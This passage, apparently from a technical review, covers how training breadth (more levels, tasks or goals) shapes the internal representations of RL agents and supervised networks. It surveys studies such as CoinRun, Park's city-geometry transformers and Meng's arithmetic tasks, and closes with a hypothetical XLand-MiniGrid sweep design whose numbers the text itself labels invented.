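| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% and 96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so even those trained on few levels had learned to play. But when an agent was trained on 100 levels, its predicted reward rose smoothly as it moved through a level, which suggests it had memorised how many steps remained. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

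Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose by 11 percentage points but interpretability ratings stayed low, so comparing only those two settings would have shown no benefit to interpretability. Most of the improvement in the ratings came between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, and it had stopped by 30,000.

The ratings are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable. The raters could also partly guess the training breadth from how smooth the predictions were, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. These flaws may have exaggerated the trend, but they seem unlikely to account for the whole rise from 14% to 85%.

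A low rating doesn't mean that information was missing, though. If one feature responded to both coins and saws, a rater would give it a low rating, but a linear probe might still separate the two by combining it with other features. The sweep shows that breadth of layouts changed how the network arranged information, but it doesn't show how much breadth changed what the network encoded.

### The diversity hypothesis

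The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis: whether a network develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction (such as visual patterns, objects or rules) depends on whether its training is varied enough at that level. A network trained on too little variety can memorise, so it doesn't need features that generalise. General features work better than memorising once training is varied enough, provided they are relevant to the task.

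CoinRun varies where objects are, but it has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules. The readable features were in the third of five convolutional layers, where the network located objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised particular arrangements of colours, and later ones mixed objects in ways that were hard to interpret. These results fit the hypothesis, which the researchers still considered "highly unproven." When they added more varied artwork to the game, one of their methods for visualising features still failed. They suggested that the game might not require much visual ability, in which case extra visual variety would do little to change the network.

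If the hypothesis is right, the aspect of the training tasks that is broadened affects which part of a network changes. Adding goals might reorganise the layers that combine the goal with the scene but have little effect on how earlier layers locate a key. A sweep over goals should therefore examine several layers.

The researchers also edited an agent's weights by hand to make it blind to saws. The share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. But when they made the saws invisible in the game, the unedited agent lost 32.2% of levels to them. The edit had removed only about 40% of the agent's ability to avoid saws, so the network must have had another way to detect them. This agent had trained on newly generated levels throughout, which suggests that even training on a very broad range of layouts can leave a network with more than one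 encoding of the same object.

### What the actor and the critic keep

In PPO, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts reward. They need different information but often share most of a network. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave each its own network and measured what information their activations contained in the Procgen games. The table compares each with a shared network.

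| What the activations reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. An ideal actor needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject." An ideal critic must also track how many parts are left, because that number affects the total reward. The number depends on the level, which helps explain why critics encode more about a level's identity.

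Garcin and colleagues compared architectures and found that the actor's activations contained almost no information linking one state to the next, while the critic's contained a lot. They didn't report how these quantities changed with the number of levels, but the difference affects how to interpret the CoinRun study, which judged features by their effect on the value function, the critic's output. An agent trained on 100 levels might have memorised them more thoroughly for predicting reward than for choosing actions. A researcher should therefore probe the actor and the critic separately, especially if she is looking for a world model.

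They also proved a limit on how much worse an agent can do on new levels than on its training levels:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}$$

Here |L| is the number of training levels, I(Z_A; L) is the information the actor's activations contain about which level it is in, and no expected return exceeds D/2 in absolute value. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, so D is 2. For an actor that identifies every level perfectly, the limit is 0.61 with 100 levels and 0.09 with 10,000. Good performance on new levels is therefore weak evidence that a broadly trained agent has stopped encoding level identity.

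More recent sweeps have varied more axes but haven't always examined activations. In Banyan, for example, Seth and colleagues found that highly diverse training made agents plateau on new task sets, even with a larger network or a transformer in place of the recurrent memory. They think later training refined the structure common to all the task sets at the expense of details specific to each new one. If so, the plateau would be indirect evidence of sharing, and a shortage of units probably wouldn't be its main cause.

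### Locating a hidden point from many yes-or-no questions

Supervised sweeps are easier to control because the researcher chooses every example and supplies the correct answer. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* combines such a sweep with a theorem about when a network must encode the variables behind its tasks.

The network receives a series of noisy, scrambled readings of a hidden point and outputs, for several lines at once, which side of each line the point is on. Each line is one task, and the network never receives the point's coordinates.

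The theorem applies to a network that gives the correct probability for every answer. If the point has D coordinates, the network must encode the best estimate of all D when three conditions hold:

- There are at least D tasks.
- The directions in which the tasks divide the space together span all D dimensions.
- The readings contain noise.

If the network's output function has the usual S shape, a linear probe can recover the estimate. If there are also many more tasks than dimensions and the lines are placed randomly, the activations represent the coordinates along perpendicular directions.

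The proof works because a probability reveals a distance. After t readings with noise of size σ, the correct probability that the point is on the positive side of line i is

$$p_i = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{t}}{\sigma}\,(c_i^\top \mu - b_i)\right)$$

where μ is the estimated position, c_i is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to the line, b_i sets where the line is, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ is 0.2 and the network has had four readings. If it gives an 84% chance that the point is to the right of a vertical line through the centre, its estimate must be 0.1 to the right. If it gives a 97.7% chance that the point is above a horizontal line through the centre, its estimate must be 0.2 above. Those two answers determine the estimated position completely.

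Without noise, every correct probability would be 0 or 1, and the answers would show only which side the point was on. In the experiments, recurrent networks trained without noise did not form the continuous two-dimensional record of position that formed in networks trained with noise. Extra noise could also replace some breadth, since networks trained on three tasks with more noise generalised about as well as networks trained on 12 tasks with less. A sweep should therefore hold noise constant as it adds tasks.

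In five recurrent networks, linear probes trained on three quarters of the space had a median R² of 0.96 on the remaining quarter, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on all four quarters. This gap shrank as the number of tasks grew. When the researchers also varied the number of dimensions, generalisation was poor with fewer tasks than dimensions and improved once there were at least as many tasks as dimensions.

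Transformers generalised almost perfectly once the number of tasks reached the number of dimensions, while recurrent networks often improved more gradually as the number of tasks grew, particularly in higher dimensions.

### Seven questions about 5,075 cities

Park tested convergence more directly, with the transformers that answered geometric questions about cities. The questions covered 5,075 real cities, each identified only by a code. The seven tasks included finding the distance between two cities, finding the angle formed by three, and determining whether two line segments cross.

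In models trained on one task, distance produced thread-like shapes, angle a two-dimensional sheet, and compass direction broken clusters. Similarity between models with no training task in common levelled off near a CKA of 0.85 in layers 4 to 6, but continued to rise in layer 3 with a third task. Training on more tasks also reduced the differences between seeds.

The single-task models were about as accurate on their own tasks as the multi-task models, except for those trained on crossing segments, which Park left out of the averages. A difference in accuracy therefore can't easily explain the convergence. Undertraining can't easily explain it either, since the representations had mostly settled after the first 15% of training.

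Models couldn't learn the crossing task alone, but they learned it when Park paired it with any other task. Park suggests that training on the other task produces an encoding of coordinates that the model can then use for the crossing task. If this is right, a broad agent might encode more than a narrow one because its easier tasks make harder ones learnable.

Park then tested whether a model trained on all seven tasks used its encoding of the cities as a single map. He invented Atlantis, a set of 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, and taught the model about them through one task at a time. If every task used the same map, learning the new cities' locations through any one task should have helped with all the others.

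Training on angles improved answers about Atlantis across all seven tasks, while training on distances helped only with distances. Park also trained models on all 21 pairs of tasks and compared each pair with the better of its two tasks trained alone. Every pair that did markedly worse included distance.

A linear probe trained to locate the ordinary cities made errors nearly ten times larger on the new Atlantis cities when the model's extra training included the distance task than when it didn't. Atlantis's location did not cause these errors, because a model trained on Atlantis from the start encoded its cities as well as any others.

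This seriously complicates the idea that breadth produces one common record. The original model answered all seven kinds of question well, and its activations contained a recognisable world map. Yet the network stored some new facts in a form it couldn't use for most of its tasks. Park suggests that the map may be more fragmented than it looks, or that the model may use one map when answering while gradient descent stores new information elsewhere. Accurate predictions and a good probe score wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

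### Sixteen tasks on integers and permutations

Meng and colleagues raised the maximum number of training tasks to 16 and kept the total amount of training fixed. Some of their networks did arithmetic on integers, and others computed properties of permutations, such as how many numbers are in their original positions. They then tested whether linear probes could recover the answers to tasks the networks had never trained on.

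In transformers trained on integers, the average R² of these probes rose from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with 16. MLPs, a simpler kind of network, showed no such rise. In transformers trained on permutations, the average rose from 0.207 with one task to 0.308 with eight, then fell to 0.301 with 16. An untrained transformer scored 0.215, so the other properties were slightly harder to read from a transformer trained on a single property than from one with random weights.

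Part of the rise may come from particular tasks rather than from breadth. Meng and colleagues chose the held-out integer tasks because each was closely related to a training task. As the training set grew, it became more likely to include those related tasks.

They examined this possibility in a transfer test. Each transformer got 20 examples of a new task, finding a number's predecessor (the number minus one). The most similar training task was finding the successor.

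| Training before the 20 examples | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks, without successor | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including successor | 72% |
| The same 8 tasks with successor removed | 17% |
| 16 tasks, including successor | 21% |
| 16 tasks with twice as much training | 36% |

Removing one task eliminated most of the benefit of the other seven. The 17% figure has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across three seeds, but the drop is much larger than that. A plot of accuracy against the number of tasks would have shown a sudden jump between four and eight, which readers could easily mistake for a threshold in breadth.

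Increasing the number of tasks from eight to 16 halved the practice on each. Doubling the total training restored that practice but recovered only about 30% of the lost accuracy, so something else must also have mattered, perhaps the choice of additional tasks or competition between them. The 16-task networks were also worse at some of their training tasks, with accuracy on addition falling from 86% to 35%. Yet probe scores for integers were highest at 16 tasks, so more information can be readable from a network even when it is worse at using some of it.

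Evidence of convergence was mixed. Pairs of transformers trained on one permutation property each, with the two properties unrelated, had an average CKA of about 0.09. In a separate experiment, pairs trained on four properties each, with none related across the pair, averaged 0.29. The difference is consistent with Park's finding that broader training makes networks more alike, but the scores are far lower than his and the two experiments used different sets of tasks.

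Meng and colleagues expected two networks to be more similar when their training sets contained more related properties. Average similarity was 0.29, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.36 with zero, one, two and four related pairs, and only one of 12 individual comparisons rose at every step. In networks trained on a single property, similarity did depend on specific mathematical relationships. For all eight related pairs, CKA was higher when the researchers transformed one network's inputs so that the two properties matched.

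### How much sharing the designs built in

An earlier paper, *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning* (Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues, 2021), also found that multi-task networks separate the underlying variables better. The team used three collections of computer-generated images with known properties, such as an object's shape and position. They made ten tasks for each collection by feeding these properties into random neural networks and using the outputs as the correct answers.

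Networks trained on all ten tasks usually scored higher than single-task and untrained networks on four measures of how cleanly a network separates the properties. In almost every comparison, even the best of the ten single-task averages was more than one standard deviation below the ten-task average. But it was unclear whether separating the properties improved performance, because the results varied between image collections.

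This experiment had only two breadths, so it can't show a trend. Its design also limits what it can show about sharing. All tasks used the same layers to process the image, and each task had its own layers for producing the answer, so the network had to use a common representation up to that point. When Maziarka and colleagues replaced the separate output layers with a single set that produced all ten answers, the properties were less cleanly separated, but still more cleanly than in single-task networks.

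The hidden-point experiment also forced the tasks to share a representation, since one internal state had to support every answer. The permutation experiment did too, because the transformer read the whole permutation before it was given the property to compute, so the activations that the researchers probed could not depend on the task. These studies provide evidence that adding tasks changes what a shared representation contains, but not that adding tasks causes a network to form one.

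Park's model had more freedom to process the same city differently for different tasks, because each question named the task before the cities. The Atlantis results suggest that it did so to some extent, at least when learning about new cities.

These results only partly resolve the concern raised by Kumar and colleagues, who found disconnected, redundant pieces in a network trained to draw one skull. Maziarka and colleagues' results fit the idea that such disorder is worst when there is only one task. But they used measures of separation, whereas Kumar and colleagues inspected individual pieces, and a network could score well on a probe and still contain redundant copies. Park cites Kumar and colleagues' work as one possible reason that new cities failed to join the map.

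### Judging the multitask scaling hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis predicts that models trained on more tasks will become more alike, because fewer representations work for all of them. This argument is sound when one set of tasks contains the other, but incomplete when two models train on different tasks.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible representations, 50 of which suit the first model's tasks and 50 of which suit the second's. Adding tasks might reduce each group to five. But if the two groups didn't overlap to begin with, the models still couldn't learn the same representation. To expect convergence, we must also assume that both sets of tasks depend on the same variables and that training favours encoding them in a similar way.

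The theorem about the hidden point justifies part of this assumption. Any two sets of lines that span the space lead an ideal network to encode the same estimated position, even if the sets share no lines. Park's tasks also depend on the same city coordinates, which may be why his models converged so strongly with only two tasks each.

The evidence supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. In small supervised transformers, training on more tasks seems to produce convergence when the tasks depend on the same few variables. The number of tasks matters less than whether they jointly determine those variables, and once they do, further tasks may add little. This would explain Park's plateau, but it doesn't fully explain why probe scores for permutations stopped rising after eight tasks while still low, or why MLPs showed no trend with integers.

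The hypothesis has much less support as an explanation of sharing, because separate routines can perform as well as a common encoding. Park's results are the most relevant here, but they are mixed. Angle training updated the model's answers for every task, while distance training did not.

### What does not carry over to agents

The theorem about the hidden point requires the network to answer every question from the same internal state, so that all the tasks constrain that state together. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* uses this requirement to explain why networks that switch tasks according to context usually don't separate the underlying variables. A goal-conditioned agent usually pursues one goal at a time, and if it sees that goal at the start of an episode, it can switch in the same way. For example, it might encode the key's position while fetching the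 key and stop encoding it while walking to the ball.

Another difference is that a supervised network learns the correct answer to each question, while an agent only has to choose good actions. What the agent encodes then depends on how it learns to choose them. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two agents to reach the same goal in a maze. One used DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, and the other used PPO. Both solved the maze, and their networks had the same architecture up to the output layers.

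If an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a two-by-two grid and the goal is in the top right, the other two corners are equivalent. Each is one move from the goal, though the best move is up from one and right from the other. DQN tended to give similar activations to equivalent states like these, while PPO tended to give similar activations to states with the same best action.

The two kinds of similarity overlapped too little to explain the result. About 30% of state pairs had the same best action, but only 5% of those were also equivalent in role. Halvagal and colleagues then tested a third algorithm, SARSA, which estimates future reward like DQN but learns from its own recent experience like PPO. Its activations resembled DQN's, so the learning objective seems to matter more than how an agent collects data. The same qualitative difference appeared in a pole-balancing task and in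 Pong.

A breadth sweep that used only PPO could reach a different conclusion from one that used DQN. With one goal, PPO does little to train a network to distinguish two key positions that call for the same move. Adding goals might make the network distinguish them, since the two positions could call for different moves under some of the new goals. A network trained with DQN might already distinguish them if they led to different rewards, in which case adding goals would appear to have a smaller effect.

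An agent's policy determines which states it sees, so its training data can change with its tasks. In supervised sweeps, Park could show every model the same cities however many tasks it had. Garcin and colleagues concluded that the critic also influenced which data their agent collected. When they separated the actor from the critic, the actor's activations contained 37% more information about future reward, although nothing trained the actor to predict it. The agent's observations also contained more of this information, and the fraction that the actor extracted hardly changed. In a sweep, new goals could likewise raise a probe score by taking the agent to more informative places, without changing how its network processes what it sees.

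This feedback can also make convergence harder to measure. Two supervised networks with different seeds learn from the same correct answers, whereas two agents may settle on different policies and then see different states. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, PPO agents with a very narrow internal layer started out favouring different actions and developed different patterns of interference between their features. The similarity between agents' representations may therefore depend on the policies they reach. A researcher could account for this by recording how often each pair of agents chooses the same action on a common set of states, and comparing CKA across task breadths only for pairs that do so equally often.

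## One complete sweep worked through with numbers

None of the studies described so far trains agents on increasing numbers of goals and then tests whether the agents use one internal record for every goal. A researcher could do this in XLand-MiniGrid. The design below is an illustration that nobody has run, and all its sharing scores are invented.

She needs a fast environment that makes agents remember where things are. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reports PPO training speeds on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, of 7,638 steps per second in Procgen and about 406,000 in its fast version of Crafter. Nikulin and colleagues trained agents in XLand-MiniGrid at about 800,000 steps per second on the same card. The sweep needs 2.25 trillion steps, which would take one RTX 4090 nine years in Procgen, 64 days in fast Crafter and 33 days in XLand-MiniGrid.

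Banyan, by Seth and colleagues, separates the axes of breadth more neatly, but its agents see the whole grid, so they never have to remember an object's position. The same objects also always combine in the same way.

### The rooms and the goals

Each episode takes place in one room of 11 by 11 squares, and the agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch around it. The 70 kinds of object have these roles:

| Objects | Role |
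|---|---|
| Yellow key, green ball, purple hexagon | Start in every room; a quarter of the goals concern each one |
| Red ball | The last quarter of the goals concern it, but it is never there at the start |
| White objects (seven shapes) | One starts in every room and can turn into the red ball; no goal names it |
| Black star | Starts in every room; no goal or rule involves it |
| The other 58 kinds | Partners for the goals; four start in every room |

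Every goal is a placement, such as "the key directly above the blue square." With 58 partners and four sides, each of the first four objects has 232 placements, or 928 in total. Each placement has two possible descriptions in the library (the key above the square, or the square below the key), so the program should keep only one.

The white object's position is the variable that no goal rewards. An agent needs to know this position only when the goal concerns the red ball. A quarter of the goals concern the red ball at every breadth, so adding goals doesn't make the position useful more often.

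The researcher varies three things:

- **Number of goals:** 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 or 384.
- **Goal depth:** one placement, or three placements of the same object in a fixed order.
- **Rules:** fixed or varied. With fixed rules, the white object turns into the red ball when the agent picks it up. With varied rules, each task has one of six triggers, which are picking it up, standing anywhere beside it, or standing on one of its four sides.

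This gives 24 combinations, or cells. The agent always receives a description of the goal and the trigger. The network combines this description with the current view before passing the result to the memory, so the memory can treat the same room differently under different goals.

The library doesn't support sequences of goals, so she has to write a small program that gives the agent the next placement once it completes the current one. To vary depth without changing the set of placements, she gives an agent with 12 goals of depth 3 the same 12 placements as an agent with 12 goals of depth 1. Each placement comes first in one goal, second in another and third in another.

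### Task draws and the success threshold

She sets aside 160 placements for testing and splits the other 768 at random into two sets of 384, each with 96 placements per object. Within each set she picks nested subsets of 192, 96, 48, 24 and 12. She repeats the split six times, which gives 12 task draws in six pairs, and the two draws in each pair have no goals in common. Each draw is used for one run in every cell, and three of the draws get a second training seed, which makes 15 runs per cell.

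The pool is small for this many draws. Two 384-goal sets from different splits share half their goals on average, so the variation between draws will look smaller than it is.

An agent enters the comparison at the first checkpoint where it reaches 80% success on the 12 placements that every agent in its draw trained on. At depth 3, the 80% applies to each stage, so an agent completes all three in a row about 51% of the time. If the threshold were 80% for the whole sequence, an agent would need about 93% at each stage, and the comparison would be between agents of unequal skill.

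The agent must also reach 80% for each of the four objects separately. Otherwise, it could pass with perfect scores on three objects and 20% on the red ball, even though it might never have learned what the white object is for.

Agents may struggle to learn to make the red ball. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 60 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, with ten seeds each. The agents easily learned tasks where the goal object was already in the room, but did poorly when they had to make an object and then put it beside another. Those agents had to work out the goal and the rules, so agents that are given both should do better. If they still fail in a pilot, the researcher could start some episodes with the red ball already made, keeping the proportion the same at every breadth.

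Nasir and colleagues attribute the worst failures partly to a lack of reward for intermediate steps, so at depth 3 she gives a third of the reward for each placement completed in order.

### What to measure

The main outcome is sharing. She measures how well an edit that redirects the agent's search for the key under one goal, such as "key above the blue square," carries over to another, such as "key left of the pink pyramid." The score is

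$$S = \frac{m_{\text{other}} - m_{\text{random}}}{m_{\text{same}} - m_{\text{random}}}$$

where m_same is how often the edit works in new episodes with the original goal, m_other is how often it works with the other goal, and m_random is how often a random push of the same size has that effect. If these are 70%, 50% and 10%, the score is 40/60, or 0.67. A score of 1 means the edit works equally well under both goals.

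The ratio is unreliable if the edit hardly works under its own goal, so she calculates it only when m_same exceeds m_random by at least 20 percentage points. She also reports how many agents fail this test.

Each draw's 12-goal set includes three placements of the key, and all the larger sets in that draw include them too. She uses these same three at every breadth, which gives six ordered pairs of goals. She does the same for the green ball and the hexagon, and the main score is the average over all 18 pairs. All test rooms use the pick-up trigger because every agent has trained with it. She applies the edits only when the object is out of sight.

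The secondary outcomes are:

- How well linear and nonlinear probes recover each object's position once it is out of sight, compared with probes on an untrained network.
- How well they recover the white object's position when the goal doesn't concern the red ball.
- How well they recover the black star's position.
- CKA between the two agents in each pair, and whether they encode the same objects.
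- Success on the 160 test placements.

Nasir and colleagues offer two useful additions. They probed both the memory's output and the layer that feeds into the memory, which receives only the current step. If a probe on that earlier layer could locate an out-of-sight object, the test would be flawed, for example because the object's position is predictable in some rooms. They also retrained each probe on growing portions of the data and scored its predictions of the next portion, so a position that the probe learns to read from a few examples scores better than one that takes thousands.

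The sweep's rules are deterministic and irreversible, so it doesn't test for a world model. Letcher and colleagues' method for extracting a model also needs each action's expected reward, which PPO doesn't estimate. The researcher could retrain some agents with PQN, the value-based algorithm that Seth and colleagues ran alongside PPO. Letcher and colleagues found that agents with higher returns tended to have more accurate models, so she should compare the retrained agents at equal success too.

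### Runs and computing time

Besides the main sweep, the design includes two controls and a pilot.

| Part | Runs |
|---|---|
| Main sweep, 24 cells with 15 runs each | 360 |
| 12-goal agents with a 384-goal agent's experience, at both depths | 30 |
| Agents with a small memory, at 12 and 384 goals | 30 |
| Pilot, ten runs each at 12, 96 and 384 goals | 30 |
| Total | 450 |

The first control tests whether a difference in experience explains the results. A trained 384-goal agent plays the first 100 steps of each episode while the 12-goal agent's network receives the same observations. The 12-goal agent then takes over and learns only from its own moves. Starting it from saved states wouldn't work well, because it would have no memory of the room.

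The second control tests whether a shortage of units forces agents to share. It uses a memory of 128 units, compared with 1,024 in the main sweep.

Each run lasts 5 billion steps. In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin and colleagues trained an agent with a 1,024-unit memory in a room of this size at about a million steps per second on one GPU. At that speed:

- One run takes 5,000 seconds, or about 1.4 hours.
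- The main sweep takes 500 GPU-hours.
- All 450 runs take 625 GPU-hours.

Real runs are usually slower. In the original XLand-MiniGrid experiments, Nikulin and colleagues needed three to five hours for 10 billion steps. At that speed, the sweep would take 675 to 1,125 GPU-hours. The 30,000 runs in *XLand-100B*, of a billion steps each, should have taken about 8,300 GPU-hours at full speed, but the whole dataset took 50,000, six times as long. That total includes the initial training and labelling billions of recorded steps, so a factor of six is probably too high for a sweep. It would mean 3,750 GPU-hours, or about 20 days on eight GPUs. Probing and editing the trained agents would take additional time.

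She should also train on symbols rather than rendered images. Images lowered the training speed to about 20,000 steps per second, at which the sweep would take 50 times as long as at full speed.

If the full crossing costs too much, she can drop some of the cells with varied rules.

| Design | Cells | Runs in the main sweep | GPU-hours at full speed | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | 24 | 360 | 500 | Nothing |
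| Varied rules only at 12 and 384 goals | 16 | 240 | 333 | The shape of the curve under varied rules |
| The same, but varied rules only at depth 1 | 14 | 210 | 292 | Whether the effect of rules depends on depth |
| Fixed rules only | 12 | 180 | 250 | Any evidence about rules |

The second design is the best compromise. Dropping intermediate breadths would save as much, but she could miss a threshold. Using fewer draws would make every comparison less certain.

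### The statistical model

Every draw contributes runs to every cell, so the 360 runs aren't independent. A mixed-effects model handles this by giving each draw its own baseline and its own response to breadth:

$$S = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \beta_2 d + \beta_3 bd + \beta_4 r + \beta_5 br + u_k + w_k b + \varepsilon$$

Here b is the number of doublings from 12 goals, so it runs from 0 to 5. The variable d is 1 for depth 3 and 0 for depth 1, and r is 1 for varied rules and 0 for fixed ones. The random effects u_k and w_k are draw k's deviations from the average baseline and slope, and ε is the remaining variation between runs.

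The most important coefficients are β₁, the effect of each doubling at depth 1 with fixed rules, and β₃, the amount added to that effect at depth 3. Suppose β₀ is 0.30, β₁ is 0.08, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is 0.04. With fixed rules, sharing would rise from 0.30 to 0.70 at depth 1 and from 0.30 to 0.90 at depth 3.

With the earlier invented standard deviations (0.06 between draws and 0.04 between seeds) and one run per draw at each breadth, the 95% interval for the total rise at depth 1 would be about ±0.05 if every draw had the same slope. If the slopes had a standard deviation of 0.02, the interval would widen to about ±0.08. More seeds wouldn't reduce this extra uncertainty much, because there would still be only 12 draws.

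The model assumes that each doubling has the same effect. To test this, she compares three curves:

$$\text{Straight line: } S = a + cb$$

$$\text{Saturating: } S = a + A\left(1 - e^{-b/\kappa}\right)$$

$$\text{Threshold: } S = a + \frac{A}{1 + e^{-(b - b_0)/s}}$$

In the saturating curve, κ sets how quickly the gains run out. In the threshold curve, b₀ is where the jump occurs and s is how gradual it is. These invented examples all start at 0.30 and end at 0.70:

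| Goals | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Saturating | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Threshold | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

She fits each curve to 11 draws, predicts the scores of the twelfth, and repeats this until she has left out every draw once. She then chooses the curve with the smallest prediction error. This penalises needless flexibility, which matters because the threshold curve has four parameters and there are only six breadths.

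With six breadths, she can tell that a jump lies between 48 and 96 goals, but she would need new runs at 60, 72 and 84 goals to tell how sudden it is. She should also plot the individual runs, in case their scores fall into a high group and a low group. None of the three curves can rise and then fall, but a version of the model with a separate average for each breadth would reveal a peak.

### What each hypothesis predicts

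| Hypothesis | Encoding | Sharing | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many goals force common variables | As goals increase, the white object becomes readable even when the agent doesn't need it | Rises with breadth among equally successful agents | Agents with no goals in common become more alike |
| Separate routines for each goal | Each object is readable mainly under the goals that need it | Stays low at every breadth, at least with a large memory | No consistent rise |
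| The same information in different formats | All agents encode the same objects, though some may need a nonlinear probe | Can be high within each agent | Agents encode the same objects, but CKA stays low, even between seeds |
| State coverage alone | All objects become more readable, including the black star | Rises, but 12-goal agents with broad experience match 384-goal agents | Rises, but again only as much as experience explains |

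The third hypothesis is compatible with the first, because each agent could develop a common record but store it in a different format. The other pairs of hypotheses conflict more directly.

If the sharing score stayed flat as the number of goals increased, that would count against the idea that many goals force common variables, provided that the 12-goal agents scored well below 1 and the edits worked under their own goals. A score close to 1 at 384 goals with the 1,024-unit memory would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis of separate routines, because the network would have room for many copies. If only the 128-unit agents shared variables, the likely explanation would be a shortage of units.

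High CKA between agents with no goals in common would count against the hypothesis that their formats differ, as long as it was well above the score for untrained networks.

The researcher would need a large gap between the 384-goal agents and the 12-goal agents that had shared their experience to reject state coverage as the whole explanation. But agents can visit the same squares and still have different experience. *AnyGoal* (2026), a benchmark that tests world models on new goals, reports that models perform poorly even when their training covered the relevant states and actions separately, because the new goals combine them in new ways. She should therefore check how often each group took the same actions in the same situations. If the 12-goal agents saw the same rooms but rarely carried the same objects through them, coverage could still explain the gap.

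Several results would be inconclusive. The 12-goal agents might already share almost perfectly, since every goal about the key involves finding it, which would leave no room for sharing to rise. This should be visible in the pilot. Sharing might also rise in the final agents but not when agents are compared at equal success, in which case breadth could be increasing sharing by making agents more competent. Or so few 12-goal agents might reach the threshold at depth 3 that the comparison would depend on a handful of unusual runs.

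A flat result could also mean that 384 goals are too few. In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin and colleagues trained a transformer on recordings of other agents learning, and its performance on new tasks kept improving as the number of goals rose from 100 to 3,000. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that an ordinary agent without planning matched Skippers only when every episode brought a new task. The researcher could add goals that put an object on a particular square, 121 for each of the four objects, but reaching thousands would require a different template.
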